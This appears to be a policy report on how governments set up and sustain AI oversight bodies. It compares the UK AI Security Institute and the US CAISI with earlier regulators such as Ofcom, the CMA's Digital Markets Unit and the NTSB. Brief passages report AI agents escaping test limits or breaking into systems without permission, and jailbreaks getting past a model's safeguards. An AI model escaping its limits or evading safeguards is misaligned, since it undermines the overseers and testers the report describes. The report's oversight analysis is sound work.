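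Passing the law first gives companies certainty and gives the finance ministry a reason to pay for staff. But duties may then apply before anyone can enforce them. The AI Act's bans on practices such as social scoring applied from 2 February 2025, but EU countries had until 2 August to name the authorities that would enforce them, so a company that ignored a ban that spring faced little risk of action by a regulator.

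A body can also work in shadow form, with staff preparing while Parliament considers the bill that will give it powers. It should then be able to act soon after the bill passes. But if the bill is late or changes a lot, the staff may prepare for duties they are never given, and the best of them may leave for jobs where they can get something done.

Even passing the bill may not end the wait. In 2017 the British Parliament passed a law requiring age checks on pornography sites, and in early 2018 ministers named the British Board of Film Classification as the regulator. The board wrote its guidance and prepared for the role, but ministers postponed the start date and, in October 2019, abandoned the scheme. Two later British cases went better, and in both the government gave the new job to an existing regulator.

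### The Digital Markets Unit

The Competition and Markets Authority (CMA) opened its Digital Markets Unit in April 2021 to prepare for a law on the largest technology companies. The law would let it set rules for a company with "strategic market status", meaning substantial and lasting power over a digital activity such as internet search. According to the UK government's *Digital Markets Unit (non-statutory)* (2021), the unit could recruit, draft guidance, advise ministers on the law and get to know the industry before the law passed. The CMA had to rely on its older powers to compel companies to do anything. Ministers promised to legislate "as soon as parliamentary time allows", but gave no date.

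The UK government funded about 55 to 60 staff for the Digital Markets Unit, according to a ministerial answer published by Parallel Parliament. But according to a CMA report, it committed to introducing a bill in the Autumn Statement of 2022, more than a year and a half after the unit launched. Parliament passed the Digital Markets, Competition and Consumers Act in May 2024, and the powers took effect on 1 January 2025, after the unit had spent three years and nine months in shadow form.

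The unit's staff did have other work. The CMA's *The Digital Markets Unit is hiring*, a recruitment post from January 2024, describes members of the unit working on cases with colleagues from across the authority. This is an advantage of putting a new function in an existing regulator, because staff who might otherwise get bored can investigate companies. A new standalone regulator would have no similar work to offer its lawyers while they waited.

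The wait also affected how the CMA used its existing powers. In 2020 it finished a study of online advertising and chose not to open a full investigation because it wanted the government to create the new regime instead. The chair of a House of Lords committee recalled in a UK Parliament transcript that the committee had called for greater urgency in setting up the unit. In December 2021 the CMA again held back from a full investigation, this time into Apple's and Google's control of mobile phones, but it changed its mind in 2022, when the law was still some way off. Apple argued that the CMA had missed its legal deadline. A tribunal agreed in March 2023, and the CMA could continue only because the Court of Appeal reversed that decision in November.

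When the CMA finally got its new powers, it opened its first case, on Google's search business, within two weeks. It gave Google strategic market status on 10 October 2025 (CMA, *Google's general search and search advertising services*). The status decisions came on schedule, but the rules meant to accompany them ran months late (Mondaq, *The CMA's SMS Investigations Into Apple And Google*).

The first changes the unit secured from Apple and Google after giving them this status were voluntary. In February 2026 the two companies offered commitments on how they review and rank apps, which the CMA said would avoid "a formal and lengthy process". Mondaq's *The United Kingdom Competition And Markets Authority Demurs From Imposing Conduct Requirements* reports that many critics found this too lenient. The arrangement still differed from AISI's voluntary one because the CMA could impose binding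 rules if the companies broke their commitments.

The unit had existed for more than five years when the CMA imposed a binding rule on Google on 3 June 2026. Google must let publishers keep their content out of its AI search features, and has nine months to comply fully. CMA rules on fair ranking and on moving personal data followed later that month.

MLex's *Digital markets unit at UK's CMA has shrunk since getting powers* reports that the unit's staff has also fallen by 16% since the powers arrived. The long wait for those powers may not be the cause, because the CMA was cutting jobs more widely in 2025. Either way, a plan that only tries to keep staff until the law passes may leave too few people to enforce it.

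### Ofcom and online safety

Ofcom had a firmer promise, as the government confirmed in December 2020 that Ofcom would regulate online safety, published a draft bill five months later and introduced the bill itself in March 2022. The National Audit Office's *Preparedness for online safety regulation* (2023) reports that Ofcom estimated in July 2020 that it would need almost 350 extra staff, and that it had 346 people working on online safety by March 2023. The Online Safety Act became law seven months later.

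The government paid for this by letting Ofcom keep some of the radio licence fees it would normally pass to the Treasury. Ofcom had spent about £56 million by March 2023 and expected the total to reach £169 million by March 2025. It had planned to start recovering its costs from the industry in 2024–25, but the bill's delays pushed that back a year.

The bill also kept changing. Ministers added duties on fraudulent advertising and pornography, and in November 2022 they dropped duties on content that was legal but harmful to adults. Ofcom lost little work because it had concentrated its early research on illegal content and child protection, which were likely to stay in the bill. Its estimate of the staff it needed rose to more than 450. Ofcom told the auditors that further delay could cause recruits to "disengage or leave", though the audit doesn't report that many had.

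The delay had some benefits too. Ofcom used the extra months to work on its codes of practice and build five new computer systems, including one where companies can register. It also hired in a sensible order, starting mainly with policy staff who could help with the bill and corporate staff who could set up the organisation. Ofcom planned to retrain some of the policy staff as supervisors once the law was in force, which gave them a reason to stay.

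The Online Safety Act became law in October 2023. Six weeks later, the Public Accounts Committee (2023) noted that Ofcom had already released some of the detail. Ofcom had to produce more than 40 codes, guides and other documents, and it could not enforce the main safety duties until the relevant codes were in place. The first codes became enforceable in March 2025. By 13 October that year, Ofcom (2025) had opened 21 investigations. That day it announced its first fine under the Act, £20,000 for the message board 4chan, which had ignored two requests for information.

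| | Digital Markets Unit | Ofcom (online safety) |
|---|---|---|
| Government confirmed the role | April 2021 | December 2020 |
| Staff before the law passed | Funding for 55 to 60 (2021) | 346 (March 2023) |
| Act became law | May 2024 | October 2023 |
| Main powers usable | January 2025 | March 2025 |
| First binding rule or fine | June 2026 | October 2025 |
| Time from the Act to that step | About two years | About two years |

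The government allocated another £72.6 million to Ofcom's online safety work for 2025–26, according to Parallel Parliament's *Ofcom* (2025). If Ofcom kept to its plans, it had spent roughly £200 million by the time it fined 4chan. Most of that paid for research, guidance and dealing with companies rather than that one fine, but it is still a lot for a government to commit to a law that might have failed.

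Ofcom has been much busier since. *Online Safety Act* (Griffiths, 2026), a letter from Ofcom's head of online safety to a House of Lords committee, reports 31 fines on 11 providers, worth over £7 million. Only two providers had paid, and their fines came to £135,000. Most of the early cases involved small overseas sites with no assets in Britain for a court to seize. Ofcom can ask a court to block a site that keeps breaking its duties, but not just because the owner hasn't paid a fine.

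A frontier AI regulator would find it easier to collect fines from Google than from a file-sharing site with no known address. But Ofcom had almost three years between its appointment and the Act to advise on the bill, and the problem with blocking orders remains. Some gaps in a law probably become obvious only when a regulator tries to use it, which is a good reason for Parliament to plan an early revision.

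### How much time did preparation save?

Both regulators needed staff already in place to move as quickly as they did at the start. The CMA opened a case within two weeks of getting its powers, and Ofcom published its first big consultation within two weeks of the Act.

Most of the next two years went on steps that the law required, which preparation could shorten only slightly. Ofcom had to consult on its codes. The CMA had to spend up to nine months investigating whether Google had strategic market status before it could consult on any rules. A frontier AI regulator would not necessarily be faster because it dealt with only a few companies. The CMA's first four investigations covered just three companies, and it was no faster than Ofcom, which regulates 100,000 or more online services.

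How Parliament writes the law could matter more. For instance, the AI Act's threshold for training computation triggers stricter duties without a long investigation. The threshold goes out of date as training methods improve, so somebody needs the power to change it. But when a developer may replace a model within a few months, an imperfect automatic test is probably better than a careful decision that takes nine months.

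### Three countries under one law

The AI Act offers a rare chance to compare how different countries prepare for the same law. Article 70 gave every member state until 2 August 2025 to name its national enforcement authorities. A week before the deadline, *Who Oversees AI in the EU?* (Pinto, 2025) found that the designations were still incomplete. Most countries were behind schedule, according to the paper's summary.

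Spain built a new agency before the EU had finished the AI Act, but hiring staff early did not make Spain's own legislation pass any faster. Spain approved the statute of the Spanish Agency for the Supervision of Artificial Intelligence (AESIA) in August 2023, and the agency began work in A Coruña in June 2024, about six weeks before the Act entered into force. Spain also ran a trial in which companies tested high-risk systems against the coming rules, and published guidance based on the results. Yet in April 2026, the *EU AI Act Member State Transposition Status Tracker 2026* (2026), an unofficial list by Agent Liability EU, still showed Spain's designations as awaiting final adoption.

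Germany chose its Federal Network Agency, which already regulates electricity, gas, telecoms, post and railways. The agency opened an AI help desk for businesses in July 2025, and in September a draft law gave it the central role. The law was still not in place in March 2026, according to Foxxe Labs' *EU AI Act's Competent Authority Crisis*, another unofficial source. The agency could answer companies' questions before it had any power to investigate them, much as the Digital Markets Unit could in 2021.

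Ireland gave the job of enforcing the EU AI Act to bodies it already had. On 16 September 2025 it announced a further group of authorities and a central coordinator, making it one of the first six countries to reach that stage, according to Technology's Legal Edge's *Ready, set, regulate* (2025). CADE's *EU AI Act enforcement gears up with 15 authorities named in Ireland* lists the central bank and the media, data protection and workplace safety regulators among the 15. Each mostly supervises AI in its own field, so the central bank covers financial services, as Bird & Bird's *EU AI Act Update* explains.

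Naming existing bodies was quick because Irish ministers could do it by regulation, without a new act. The coordinator has taken longer. Foxxe Labs' *Ireland Leads EU AI Act Implementation with First National Competent Authorities Designation* reports that the outline of a 2026 bill provided for a National AI Office by August of that year. Naming 15 authorities on one day doesn't mean any of them has staff who can examine an AI system.

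Ireland spread the work across existing regulators, which is the most common choice. *Who Will Enforce the EU AI Act?*, from the Irish research centre ADAPT, finds that 67% of the countries it mapped did the same, while about 27% gave most of the work to one main body.

The comparison can't establish that spreading the work is the fastest approach, because countries chose their own arrangements, and a country with capable regulators has more reason to use them. Other national circumstances also differed. An election in February 2025 interrupted Germany's legislation, and Spain's minority government has trouble passing any law. Ireland hosts the European headquarters of many American technology companies, so it had unusual reasons to look organised.

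Designation is also a weak measure of success, because it shows only that a country has done the paperwork. Even the number of designated authorities depends on the definition used. A tracker from IAPP, an association of privacy professionals, separates authorities that a country has officially designated from those it has only named in a draft law. A better measure would be how well each authority handles its first serious case. It will take a while to find out, because in July 2026 the EU postponed the duties on high-risk systems, the largest part of the authorities' work, to December 2027 and August 2028.

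The delay in those duties also shows how passing the law first can fail. A legal deadline arrives before much of the enforcement system is ready, so legislators postpone it. Companies that prepared on time then have some reason to regret it, and they may take the next deadline less seriously.

### What can start without a law

A testing body can begin most of its work immediately. The table shows which steps a government can take by ministerial decision and which require legislation.

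| Function | Before a law | What a law adds |
|---|---|---|
| Testing models | With the developer's consent, or on open-weight models | A right of access |
| Writing codes and guidance | Drafts and informal discussion | Legal force |
| Collecting incident reports | Voluntary reports | A duty to report, and protection for employees who do |
| Demanding documents | Only under an existing regulator's powers | A right that covers all frontier developers |
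| Charging the industry | Rarely possible | A regular income |
| Fines, pauses and withdrawals | No | The power itself, with a right of appeal |

A government could recruit testers immediately, policy staff when it starts to draft the bill, and most of the enforcement team once the bill is close to passing. Testers have plenty to do from their first day, so a long wait for legislation is less likely to drive them away. Lawyers hired to fine companies have very little to do until there are rules to enforce. Ofcom did something like this, and it could fill gaps with people from its other departments. A new agency would have no other departments to draw on, so it would need to appoint its chief executive and arrange its payroll while the bill was still in Parliament.

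The powers don't all have to start together either. Ofcom planned to start with its new right to demand information, so that it could learn more about the industry while it was still writing the codes. The same sequence would suit frontier AI. A right of access and a duty to report serious incidents need fairly little detail, and both would produce evidence for the harder rules on when a developer must delay or withdraw a model. Parliament could put these two in a short law and legislate for the rest later.

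A serious objection to that plan is that the short law might satisfy ministers, who would then never introduce the long one, and the regulator would know about a dangerous model without being able to stop it. Parliament could reduce this risk by including a temporary power to pause a release in an emergency. A court would have to confirm any pause within days. Griffiths raises the idea of a similar power for Ofcom to order urgent interim action on online safety, because the present route through the courts is slow. Companies would dislike such a power, and it would need tight limits, but it would take much less work to write than a complete licensing system.

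### How to keep a temporary arrangement temporary

AISI has already continued for three years after the taskforce it grew from ended, and temporary bodies tend to persist. Stix (2021) argues in *Foundations for the Future* that institutions are difficult to change once set up, and that early choices about AI institutions will limit later ones. Stix also notes that governments surprised by events often use existing institutions because that is quicker than building new ones. If a serious AI incident happened in Britain next year, ministers would very likely turn to AISI, whether or not it had the powers for the job.

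The easiest safeguard is to set a date by which ministers must introduce a bill or publish their reasons for not doing so. The Digital Markets Unit's terms of reference could have set such a date for the end of 2022. This requirement doesn't assume that a law is necessary. If AISI's voluntary access worked well for several years, ministers could say so and set another date.

Deadlines in legislation are stronger, though they don't always work. They are more useful when an organisation already has its staff. In the final months of the Online Safety Bill, ministers required Ofcom to finish its main codes within 18 months of the bill becoming law, and the first were enforceable after 17. Most EU countries, by contrast, missed a legal deadline, probably because many of their governments still had to choose an authority and pass a law of their own, while Ofcom already had hundreds of people working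 on its codes.

Ministers can also include the powers in a bill that is already planned. Parliament gave the CMA its digital powers in the same act that set new rules on consumer protection. The new body then does not have to compete for a bill of its own, but disputes over other parts of the bill can delay its powers. Arguments over free speech held up the Online Safety Bill, including Ofcom's power to demand documents from companies, though they had little to do with that power. A right of access for AI testers would be safer in a short bill, or in one that few people oppose.

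It would be better to set the start date of the new powers in the act itself than to end the unit's funding on a fixed date unless Parliament had voted on its future. The age-check scheme of 2017 had no start date in its act, and ministers were able to abandon it by never bringing it into force. A funding deadline would be the strongest commitment and would get ministers' attention. But it would also encourage the best testers to look for other jobs as the date approached, and a government distracted by an election could lose the whole team by accident.

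## How new bodies get on with the ones already there

AISI can measure how well a model hacks, but the National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) knows more about what attackers are already doing, and only the financial regulators can make a bank fix its systems. A testing body needs help from organisations like these from the start, whatever Parliament later decides about its powers. How much they help depends partly on what they lose because of the new body.

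### Why incumbents help or resist

Overlapping remits cause the most visible arguments. *White House Reins In AI-Testing Unit as National-Security Concerns Grow*, a Wall Street Journal report published by Hindustan Times, describes one from June 2026. After President Trump gave security agencies the leading role in evaluating models, some American officials complained that his order had told a new group to do what CAISI, then less than three years old, was already doing.

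Money and staff matter too, since Ofcom, the NCSC and AISI all want people who understand machine learning. But the political scientist James Q. Wilson argued in *Bureaucracy* (1989) that agencies often care more about autonomy than about growth. For years J. Edgar Hoover kept the FBI out of drug enforcement because he feared the work would corrupt his agents, even though it would have brought him more of them. If Wilson is right, an existing agency may be glad to leave a risky new task to another body but fight hard for a task it considers its own. AISI was fortunate because it took little from existing bodies. The Consumer Financial Protection Bureau in the US, by contrast, took over powers from seven older agencies.

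Control of data is a less obvious problem. AISI learns about unreleased models under confidentiality agreements, the intelligence agencies hold classified information about attackers, and bank supervisors know which firms have weak defences. The governor of the Bank of England told Parliament's Treasury Committee in a July 2026 letter that the Bank could not publish some of what it knew about individual firms (Bailey, 2026). Judging how much damage a new model could do to British banking would take all three kinds of information, and lawyers have to work out what each organisation may share.

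A written warning also exposes a regulator to blame if it does nothing and the harm occurs, because everyone can see that it knew. Some officials would therefore rather not get the warning. A regulator that already wants to act can use the same document to defend its decision, pointing to an independent test when firms complain about the cost.

### Ways to manage an overlap

*Looking Ahead* (Thurnherr, Uuk and colleagues, 2025) describes four levels of engagement that AISI and the EU AI Office could use where their mandates overlap: collaboration, coordination, communication and separation. The same levels could describe relations between two bodies in one country. Including separation is sensible because joint work takes specialists' time and some overlaps do no harm.

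The easiest tool to set up is a written agreement, usually called a memorandum of understanding, which sets out who will do what but which normally neither side can enforce in court. The U.S. Department of Energy's *DOE and Commerce Department Sign Memorandum of Understanding* (2024) announced one covering safety research and the testing of advanced models. It allowed the energy laboratories to lend their expertise to NIST and its AI institute, according to ExecutiveGov. Planned work included the risks AI models pose to energy supplies and other critical infrastructure. NIST and the energy department signed another memorandum in 2026, as part of a programme called the Genesis Mission, and were still discussing what else to do under it. These agreements are easy to sign because they commit nobody to very much, a weakness shared by Britain's Digital Regulation Cooperation Forum.

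Secondments often achieve more, because someone who has worked in both places knows whom to call and what those people will object to. But employers are least willing to lend their most useful staff. CAISI has a lighter arrangement that lets evaluators from elsewhere in government join its tests.

Sharing a laboratory makes sense when a second one would be too expensive, as when a civilian AI unit needs a nuclear weapons laboratory to check a chatbot's answers. But the laboratory's owner decides whose work comes first, and a visiting AI team may have to wait.

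Under a lead-agency rule, one organisation is responsible for a type of risk and the others support it. The Biden administration's national security memorandum on AI put the National Nuclear Security Administration, the part of the energy department that looks after nuclear weapons, in charge of testing frontier models for nuclear and radiological risks on behalf of the whole government (U.S. Department of Energy, *DOE and NNSA Advance Historic Effort to Harness AI National Security Mission*). This was an easy case because few other agencies have the knowledge. Cyber security is much harder to assign because the NSA, CAISI and CISA (the federal cyber-defence agency) can all make a reasonable claim to it.

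A law can require an organisation to respond to findings in writing, with reasons, by a deadline. Neither AISI nor CAISI can invoke such a duty, but American accident investigators have been able to for fifty years.

### The Government Digital Service

By 2010 British departments ran hundreds of separate websites and depended on a few large suppliers for their IT, often at great expense. Martha Lane Fox, an internet entrepreneur, advised ministers to put a central team in charge of the government's online services. They set up the Government Digital Service (GDS) in the Cabinet Office in 2011.

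GDS was a small expert unit at the centre of government, as AISI is now, but it could also influence spending. Departments needed Cabinet Office approval for IT projects above set limits, and GDS staff examined the requests. New online services also had to meet GDS's standard before launch. Francis Maude, the minister for the Cabinet Office, took its side when departments complained.

The early results were good. GDS launched a single website, GOV.UK, in October 2012, and the departments and then hundreds of smaller bodies moved onto it over about two years. GDS also claimed that the spending controls had saved more than £1 billion over five years, though any such estimate depends on what departments would otherwise have bought.

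Departments increasingly resented the Government Digital Service (GDS), which could hold up their projects but wouldn't have to run the services afterwards. The most painful case was a new system for paying farm subsidies, which GDS had pressed the environment department to build differently. In March 2015 the online application had to be abandoned for that year, and farmers went back to paper forms. The National Audit Office and the Public Accounts Committee both criticised the conflict between senior people from the department, the payments agency and GDS.

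The tax authority was powerful enough to keep its own login system when GDS built an identity-checking service called Verify. GDS expected 25 million people to use Verify by 2020, but the National Audit Office found that it had only 3.6 million users in February 2019. Verify also had technical problems, and many people who tried to sign up failed, so the tax authority's caution was at least partly justified.

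GDS had most success where departments gave up little, such as their own websites. A tax authority risks more by giving up control of its login system, because it gets the blame and loses revenue when customers can't log in. Maude left his post in 2015, and GDS's first director and several of his colleagues left soon after. The auditors concluded in 2017 that GDS had changed how government approached technology but had struggled to redefine its role, and a government review in January 2025 still found digital services fragmented. If ministers ever let AISI veto departments' purchases of AI systems, they should probably also make it share responsibility for the resulting delays and failures.

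### The National Transportation Safety Board

When Congress created the US Department of Transportation in 1967, it attached the new National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB) to it. The board investigated crashes, and the Federal Aviation Administration, which regulated aircraft, was in the same department. Such an arrangement is awkward because an honest investigator will sometimes conclude that the regulator made a mistake.

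One example began in June 1972, when the cargo door of a DC-10 blew open over Ontario. The pilots managed to land. The board recommended changes to the door and the cabin floor, but the FAA accepted an informal arrangement with the manufacturer instead of issuing a binding order. In March 1974 the cargo door of another DC-10 blew open near Paris, and all 346 people on board died.

Congress made the board fully independent from April 1975, partly because of the DC-10 and partly because members suspected the White House of political interference in the board. Congress wrote in the new law that no agency could investigate properly unless it was "totally separate and independent" from the others. The law did not let the board regulate anyone, but the board can demand evidence, publish its conclusions and make recommendations. When a recommendation is addressed to the transport department, the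 secretary has to reply within 90 days, saying whether the department will adopt it and, if not, why.

The board says that recipients have adopted more than 80% of its recommendations. This is impressive for an organisation that can't enforce them, but a new warning label counts the same as a redesigned aircraft. Investigators can also raise the rate by recommending changes they expect recipients to accept. Regulators have to consider costs that the board can largely ignore, so some refusals are reasonable.

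Some of the board's recommendations have taken decades to carry out. After a train collision in Connecticut in 1969, the board called for equipment that would stop a train automatically when its driver missed a signal. Congress made this compulsory on many lines in 2008, after a collision in Los Angeles killed 25 people, and the railways finished installing it in 2020. By contrast, the government agreed within days when the board asked the FAA in March 2025 to close a helicopter route near Washington's Reagan airport, where a collision had killed 67 people that January.

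RAND researchers found in 1999 that staff at the National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB) were overworked. They also worried about its "party system", in which manufacturers and airlines help investigate their own crashes because they know the aircraft best. AISI depends on developers for much the same reason, but the NTSB at least leads the investigation and can demand evidence from unwilling companies.

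### Splitting the Atomic Energy Commission

From 1954 the US Atomic Energy Commission was responsible for both encouraging nuclear power and making it safe. By the early 1970s critics thought it was putting encouragement ahead of safety. At hearings that began in 1972, scientists from the commission's laboratories doubted that emergency cooling systems would work as well as the commission assumed, and some said their managers had discouraged them from speaking up.

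Congress abolished the Atomic Energy Commission in 1974. It gave regulation to a new Nuclear Regulatory Commission, and research, promotion and weapons to an agency that became part of the energy department three years later. Safety was one motive, but after the oil embargo of 1973 the White House also wanted an organisation that would develop new energy sources faster.

The Nuclear Regulatory Commission met little of the usual resistance because it was largely made up of the incumbents. It inherited the Atomic Energy Commission's regulatory staff, rules and unfinished licensing cases, but not the national laboratories, where much of the safety expertise was. Congress therefore required the Energy Research and Development Administration to do research for the regulator on request and at the regulator's expense. This was a stronger arrangement than today's voluntary memorandum between NIST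 and the Department of Energy.

In March 1979 a reactor at Three Mile Island in Pennsylvania partly melted down. Four years after the split, the regulator still had many of the same staff, and a presidential commission found that the old promotional attitude still influenced it. The commission also found that the regulator had failed to pass on the lessons of a similar, milder incident at an Ohio plant in 1977. After the accident, the regulator put resident inspectors at every plant and tightened operator training. A unified agency might have had to make the same changes, so it is hard to say how much the split contributed to them.

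Later critics made the opposite complaint, that a regulator with no responsibility for energy supply had little reason to approve anything quickly. In 2024 Congress told the agency to rewrite its mission so that regulation would not unnecessarily limit the benefits of nuclear power.

The case is relevant to the EU AI Office and CAISI, which both combine safety work with helping their own industry. Giving those jobs to separate bodies would remove a conflict of interest. But if the same officials staffed the new safety body, their decisions might not change much at first, judging by Three Mile Island.

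### AISI, the cyber centre and the Bank of England

AISI seems to get on well with the NCSC. AISI's *Harnessing frontier AI for cyber defence* introduces an article the two wrote together on using AI to strengthen systems, detect intrusions and automate the response. They have also worked together on the government's computers, in a pilot run by a coordination centre that the NCSC shared with the science department. The UK Government's *When AI Leaves the Lab* describes weekly sessions where teams from nine public organisations used frontier models to search the government's published code for weaknesses.

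In a month they produced 407 findings for £13,000 in model charges, or about £32 each, not counting salaries. Some of the weaknesses were already known and under control. Others were serious, including one that let an outsider post a specially written comment to run code on a system supporting an important public service. The teams fixed all the critical weaknesses and found no evidence that anyone had exploited them.

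The pilot gave every participant something it wanted without taking away anyone's powers. Departments got their software repaired, and AISI was able to test its laboratory results on real code, where they mostly held up. As AISI's research had suggested, a well-designed process mattered more than having the very best model. But the models produced possible findings much faster than people could check them, and departments still had to do the repairs. More testing by AISI will be of limited use if existing bodies don't have enough staff to deal with the results.

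The Bank of England is the clearest public example of a British regulator using an AISI test. In April 2026, while AISI was testing Anthropic's Mythos, the Bank was preparing to discuss the model with the Treasury, the Financial Conduct Authority and the NCSC, according to City AM's *AI security officials test Anthropic cyber threat*. They were to meet in an existing forum on keeping financial services running, which the Bank co-chairs with the banks' trade body. AISI joined a discussion there in May.

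On 15 May the Bank, the FCA and the Treasury told financial firms to prepare for faster, AI-driven attacks. MLex's *UK financial services firms warned of frontier AI cyber risks* (2026) linked the warning to British test results for Mythos Preview and OpenAI's GPT-5.5. But the FCA's published version of the joint statement refers firms to the NCSC and the industry forum for advice and does not mention AISI. It also says it is "not intended to introduce new expectations".

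AISI became more visible in the summer. The Bank of England's Financial Policy Committee, which watches for threats to the whole financial system, judged that frontier AI had significantly increased cyber risks (*Record of the Financial Policy Committee meeting on 26 June 2026*, 2026). The Bank's July report on financial stability drew on AISI's testing, according to UK Finance (2026), the banks' trade body. In his letter of 9 July, Bailey cited AISI's evaluation of GPT-5.5 as evidence that Mythos was no longer the only model with such abilities.

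He used the result carefully, writing that success in a simulated attack did not by itself show that a model could reliably break into a well-defended real target. AISI can estimate what a model can do, and the Bank knows more about the systems it would be attacking, so the two should work together in roughly this way.

The effect of AISI's tests is less clear. Anthropic's announcement had already alarmed the banks, and the Bank might have issued the same warning without AISI. But the independent results gave the Bank something to rely on besides a developer's claims about its own product. In July the Bank was planning to consult on rules for managing cyber risk and to add AI to its stress tests. It was also considering whether important firms should be able to rebuild their systems from nothing after an attack. If the Bank did require this, it would be much stronger evidence of AISI's influence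 than a footnote in a letter.

The Treasury Committee had also asked who was in charge. Bailey replied that cyber resilience was "inherently a shared responsibility" between regulators, government and the security authorities, with the Treasury as the lead department for the sector. That is accurate, but after a serious failure these bodies could easily disagree about who should have acted.

Finance is also the easiest case for AISI, because the Bank is an expert regulator and hacking is one of AISI's strongest subjects. In an April 2026 ministerial answer in Parallel Parliament's *Artificial Intelligence* (2026), Narayan described AISI's role as building evidence to inform government decisions. Somebody still has to turn that evidence into requirements for a hospital or a benefits office, and no British body clearly has that job. No British regulator is known to have fined a company or blocked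 a product because of an AISI test.

### CAISI and the agencies around it

In November 2024 the American institute formed a taskforce, known as TRAINS, to test models for national security risks. According to the U.S. Department of Energy, it covers nuclear, chemical, biological and cyber risks as well as conventional military uses. The department and ten of its national laboratories joined, along with the defence and homeland security departments, the NSA and the National Institutes of Health. One of the laboratories, the Pacific Northwest National Laboratory, confirmed its membership the following month (PNNL, 2024).

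TRAINS continued under a new president and after the institute's name and priorities changed. By May 2026 it had participants from more than ten agencies, according to NIST. The agencies probably found it useful, since CAISI had relationships with developers and the others had specialist knowledge. NIST also announced that CAISI's agreements with developers that month provided for testing in classified environments.

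Chairing the taskforce did not protect CAISI. Before the June halt to its public assessments, White House officials had told CAISI to take down its announcement of the May agreements while they finished the executive order, according to the Wall Street Journal. Sean Cairncross, the national cyber director, and his allies reportedly wanted more say over evaluation. The NSA got the final say, through a benchmark. Christopher Koopman of the Abundance Institute, a pro-technology think tank, complained on X that companies "can't see or contest" the benchmark (Breaking Defense (2026)).

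CAISI's defenders mostly came from outside the agencies. OpenAI spoke to officials about preserving CAISI's role, and Senator Ted Budd wrote to Cairncross and the president's science adviser about the reported halt to publication (Budd 2026). By late August the NSA's deputy director wanted access to "all" AI models (DiMolfetta 2026). The chair of a taskforce has the right to call meetings, but the White House can still give the chair's work to somebody else.

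CAISI kept testing models internally and coordinating with other agencies after the halt. On 20 October, under its new name, it joined the NSA and CISA in publishing ten practices for handling incidents during the training and evaluation of AI agents, such as an agent breaking into a system without permission (NSA (2026)). The advice is useful after the Hugging Face attack, though developers are free to ignore it. The joint publication also suggests that the security agencies are comfortable issuing general guidance with a civilian body. An unflattering report on a particular company's model would test the relationship better.

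Congress may add another body whose duties overlap with CAISI's. On 8 October, two Democratic members reintroduced a bill to create an AI security taskforce inside CISA to review existing safety work and advise on cyber risks, according to MeriTalk. The taskforce would, usefully, have to brief congressional committees twice a year, so other agencies could not overlook it.

### What makes an incumbent answer

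The NTSB shows that an organisation without regulatory powers can influence a much larger regulator for decades. But it knows whom to address, it publishes its recommendations, and the department has to reply by a set date. The NTSB also investigates accidents that have already happened, so nobody can dismiss the danger as speculative. AISI mostly warns about harms that haven't happened yet, and such warnings are much easier to put off.

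Existing bodies also respond when they expect to take the blame. The Bank of England would face serious blame if a cyber attack brought down the payment system after AISI had warned about it. Parliament can increase this pressure. The chair of the Treasury Committee wrote to Bailey on 25 June and received a detailed seven-page reply two weeks later. In September the chair of another committee asked Narayan for an update after OpenAI's agents escaped their test limits (House of Commons' *AI safety and ARIA governance* (2026)). These letters help, but MPs choose the questions and may not know what worries the testers most.

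Britain could copy the American duty fairly easily. AISI would send a few formal recommendations a year to a named regulator or minister, who would have 90 days to accept them or publish reasons for refusing. Either side could leave out details that would help an attacker. Ministers could start this for their own departments without a new law, and independent regulators could agree to join. AISI would have to start recommending action as well as supplying evidence. A recommendation about a danger in a frontier model itself would have to go to a minister, because no regulator is responsible for such dangers.

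A duty to reply to a recommendation doesn't oblige anyone to act on it. The railways took half a century to install the equipment that the NTSB wanted, whereas a dangerous model could be in use around the world within a day of its release. When a finding is urgent, AISI would need to be able to reach someone the same day who has the power to stop the release.

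## What happens when political support changes

AISI has worked under three prime ministers and CAISI under two presidents. Neither was established by statute, so both have lasted because each new leader chose to keep them.

### How long agencies last

Herbert Kaufman's *Are Government Organizations Immortal?* (1976) found that 148 of 175 US federal organisations that existed in 1923, about 85%, still existed fifty years later. This fit the traditional view that government agencies almost never die. But the sample overstates agencies' durability, because every organisation in it had already survived its first years.

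In *The Politics of Agency Termination* (2002), David Lewis avoided that problem by following agencies from their creation. Of the more than 400 US federal agencies he tracked, all created after 1946, 62% no longer existed by 1997. The exact share depends on how one counts agencies that were renamed or merged into larger ones, since much of their work may have continued. Political turnover was one of the main causes, and agencies were most at risk when opponents of the people who had created them came to power.

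Lewis later found that agencies insulated from the president lasted longer. Insulating features include a place outside the cabinet departments, a commission instead of a single head, and fixed terms of office. He and William Howell also studied 425 agencies created between 1946 and 1995, and found that those that presidents and their departments set up on their own authority were much less insulated than those Congress created.

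Together these results suggest that a body without a statute is likely to be shorter-lived than one with a statute. Some of the difference is probably due to political backing rather than the law itself. Congress legislates to protect an agency only when enough members care about it, and those members can keep defending it afterwards.

British evidence suggests that good performance may not protect a testing unit from closure. In *The Politics of Agency Death*, Oliver James and colleagues studied British executive agencies between 1989 and 2012. Ministers can generally close these agencies, and could close AISI, without an act of Parliament. They were more likely to close an agency that earlier ministers had created, especially if it was often in the news. Agencies that missed their targets were at no greater risk than agencies that met them, and the replacements performed no better.

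By these standards, the two AI bodies did well to survive a change of governing party. Each got a new name within eight months of the change, which may have helped, because a minister who has renamed a unit can treat it as his own without closing it.

### How CAISI survived 2025

The Commerce Department announced the US AI Safety Institute on 1 November 2023, two days after President Biden signed his executive order on AI. In August 2024 the institute signed testing agreements with OpenAI and Anthropic, and by the end of the year it had published an evaluation of a model from each. It reported that publicly known jailbreaks got past the safeguards of Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet. Brookings' *A technical AI government agency plays a vital role* (2025) describes this work, notes that the institute was still temporary, and calls for Congress to make it permanent.

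Trump revoked Biden's order in January 2025, but the institute continued because the Commerce Department, not the order, had set it up. *AI safety advocates slam Trump administration's reported targeting of standards agency* (Meyer, 2025) cites news reports from February that the administration was about to dismiss as many as 500 of NIST's roughly 3,400 staff. The cuts would fall on people still on probation, which usually lasts for the first year of a federal job. Most of the institute's staff were that new, so it could have lost most of them through an employment rule unrelated to AI, without the government deciding to close it. The institute's first director, Elizabeth Kelly, had announced two weeks before the reports that she was leaving.

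The institute survived this too, although the new administration disliked almost everything about its predecessor's AI policy. The new commerce secretary, Howard Lutnick, had praised NIST's AI scientists at his confirmation hearing. In June 2025 he turned the institute into CAISI, complaining that "censorship and regulations have been used under the guise of national security". The organisation changed less than this language suggested. In *NIST Announcements*, a set of slides for NIST's advisers, acting director Burkhardt (2025) said that CAISI would stay within NIST and act as industry's main point of contact for testing.

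### Two directors in three months

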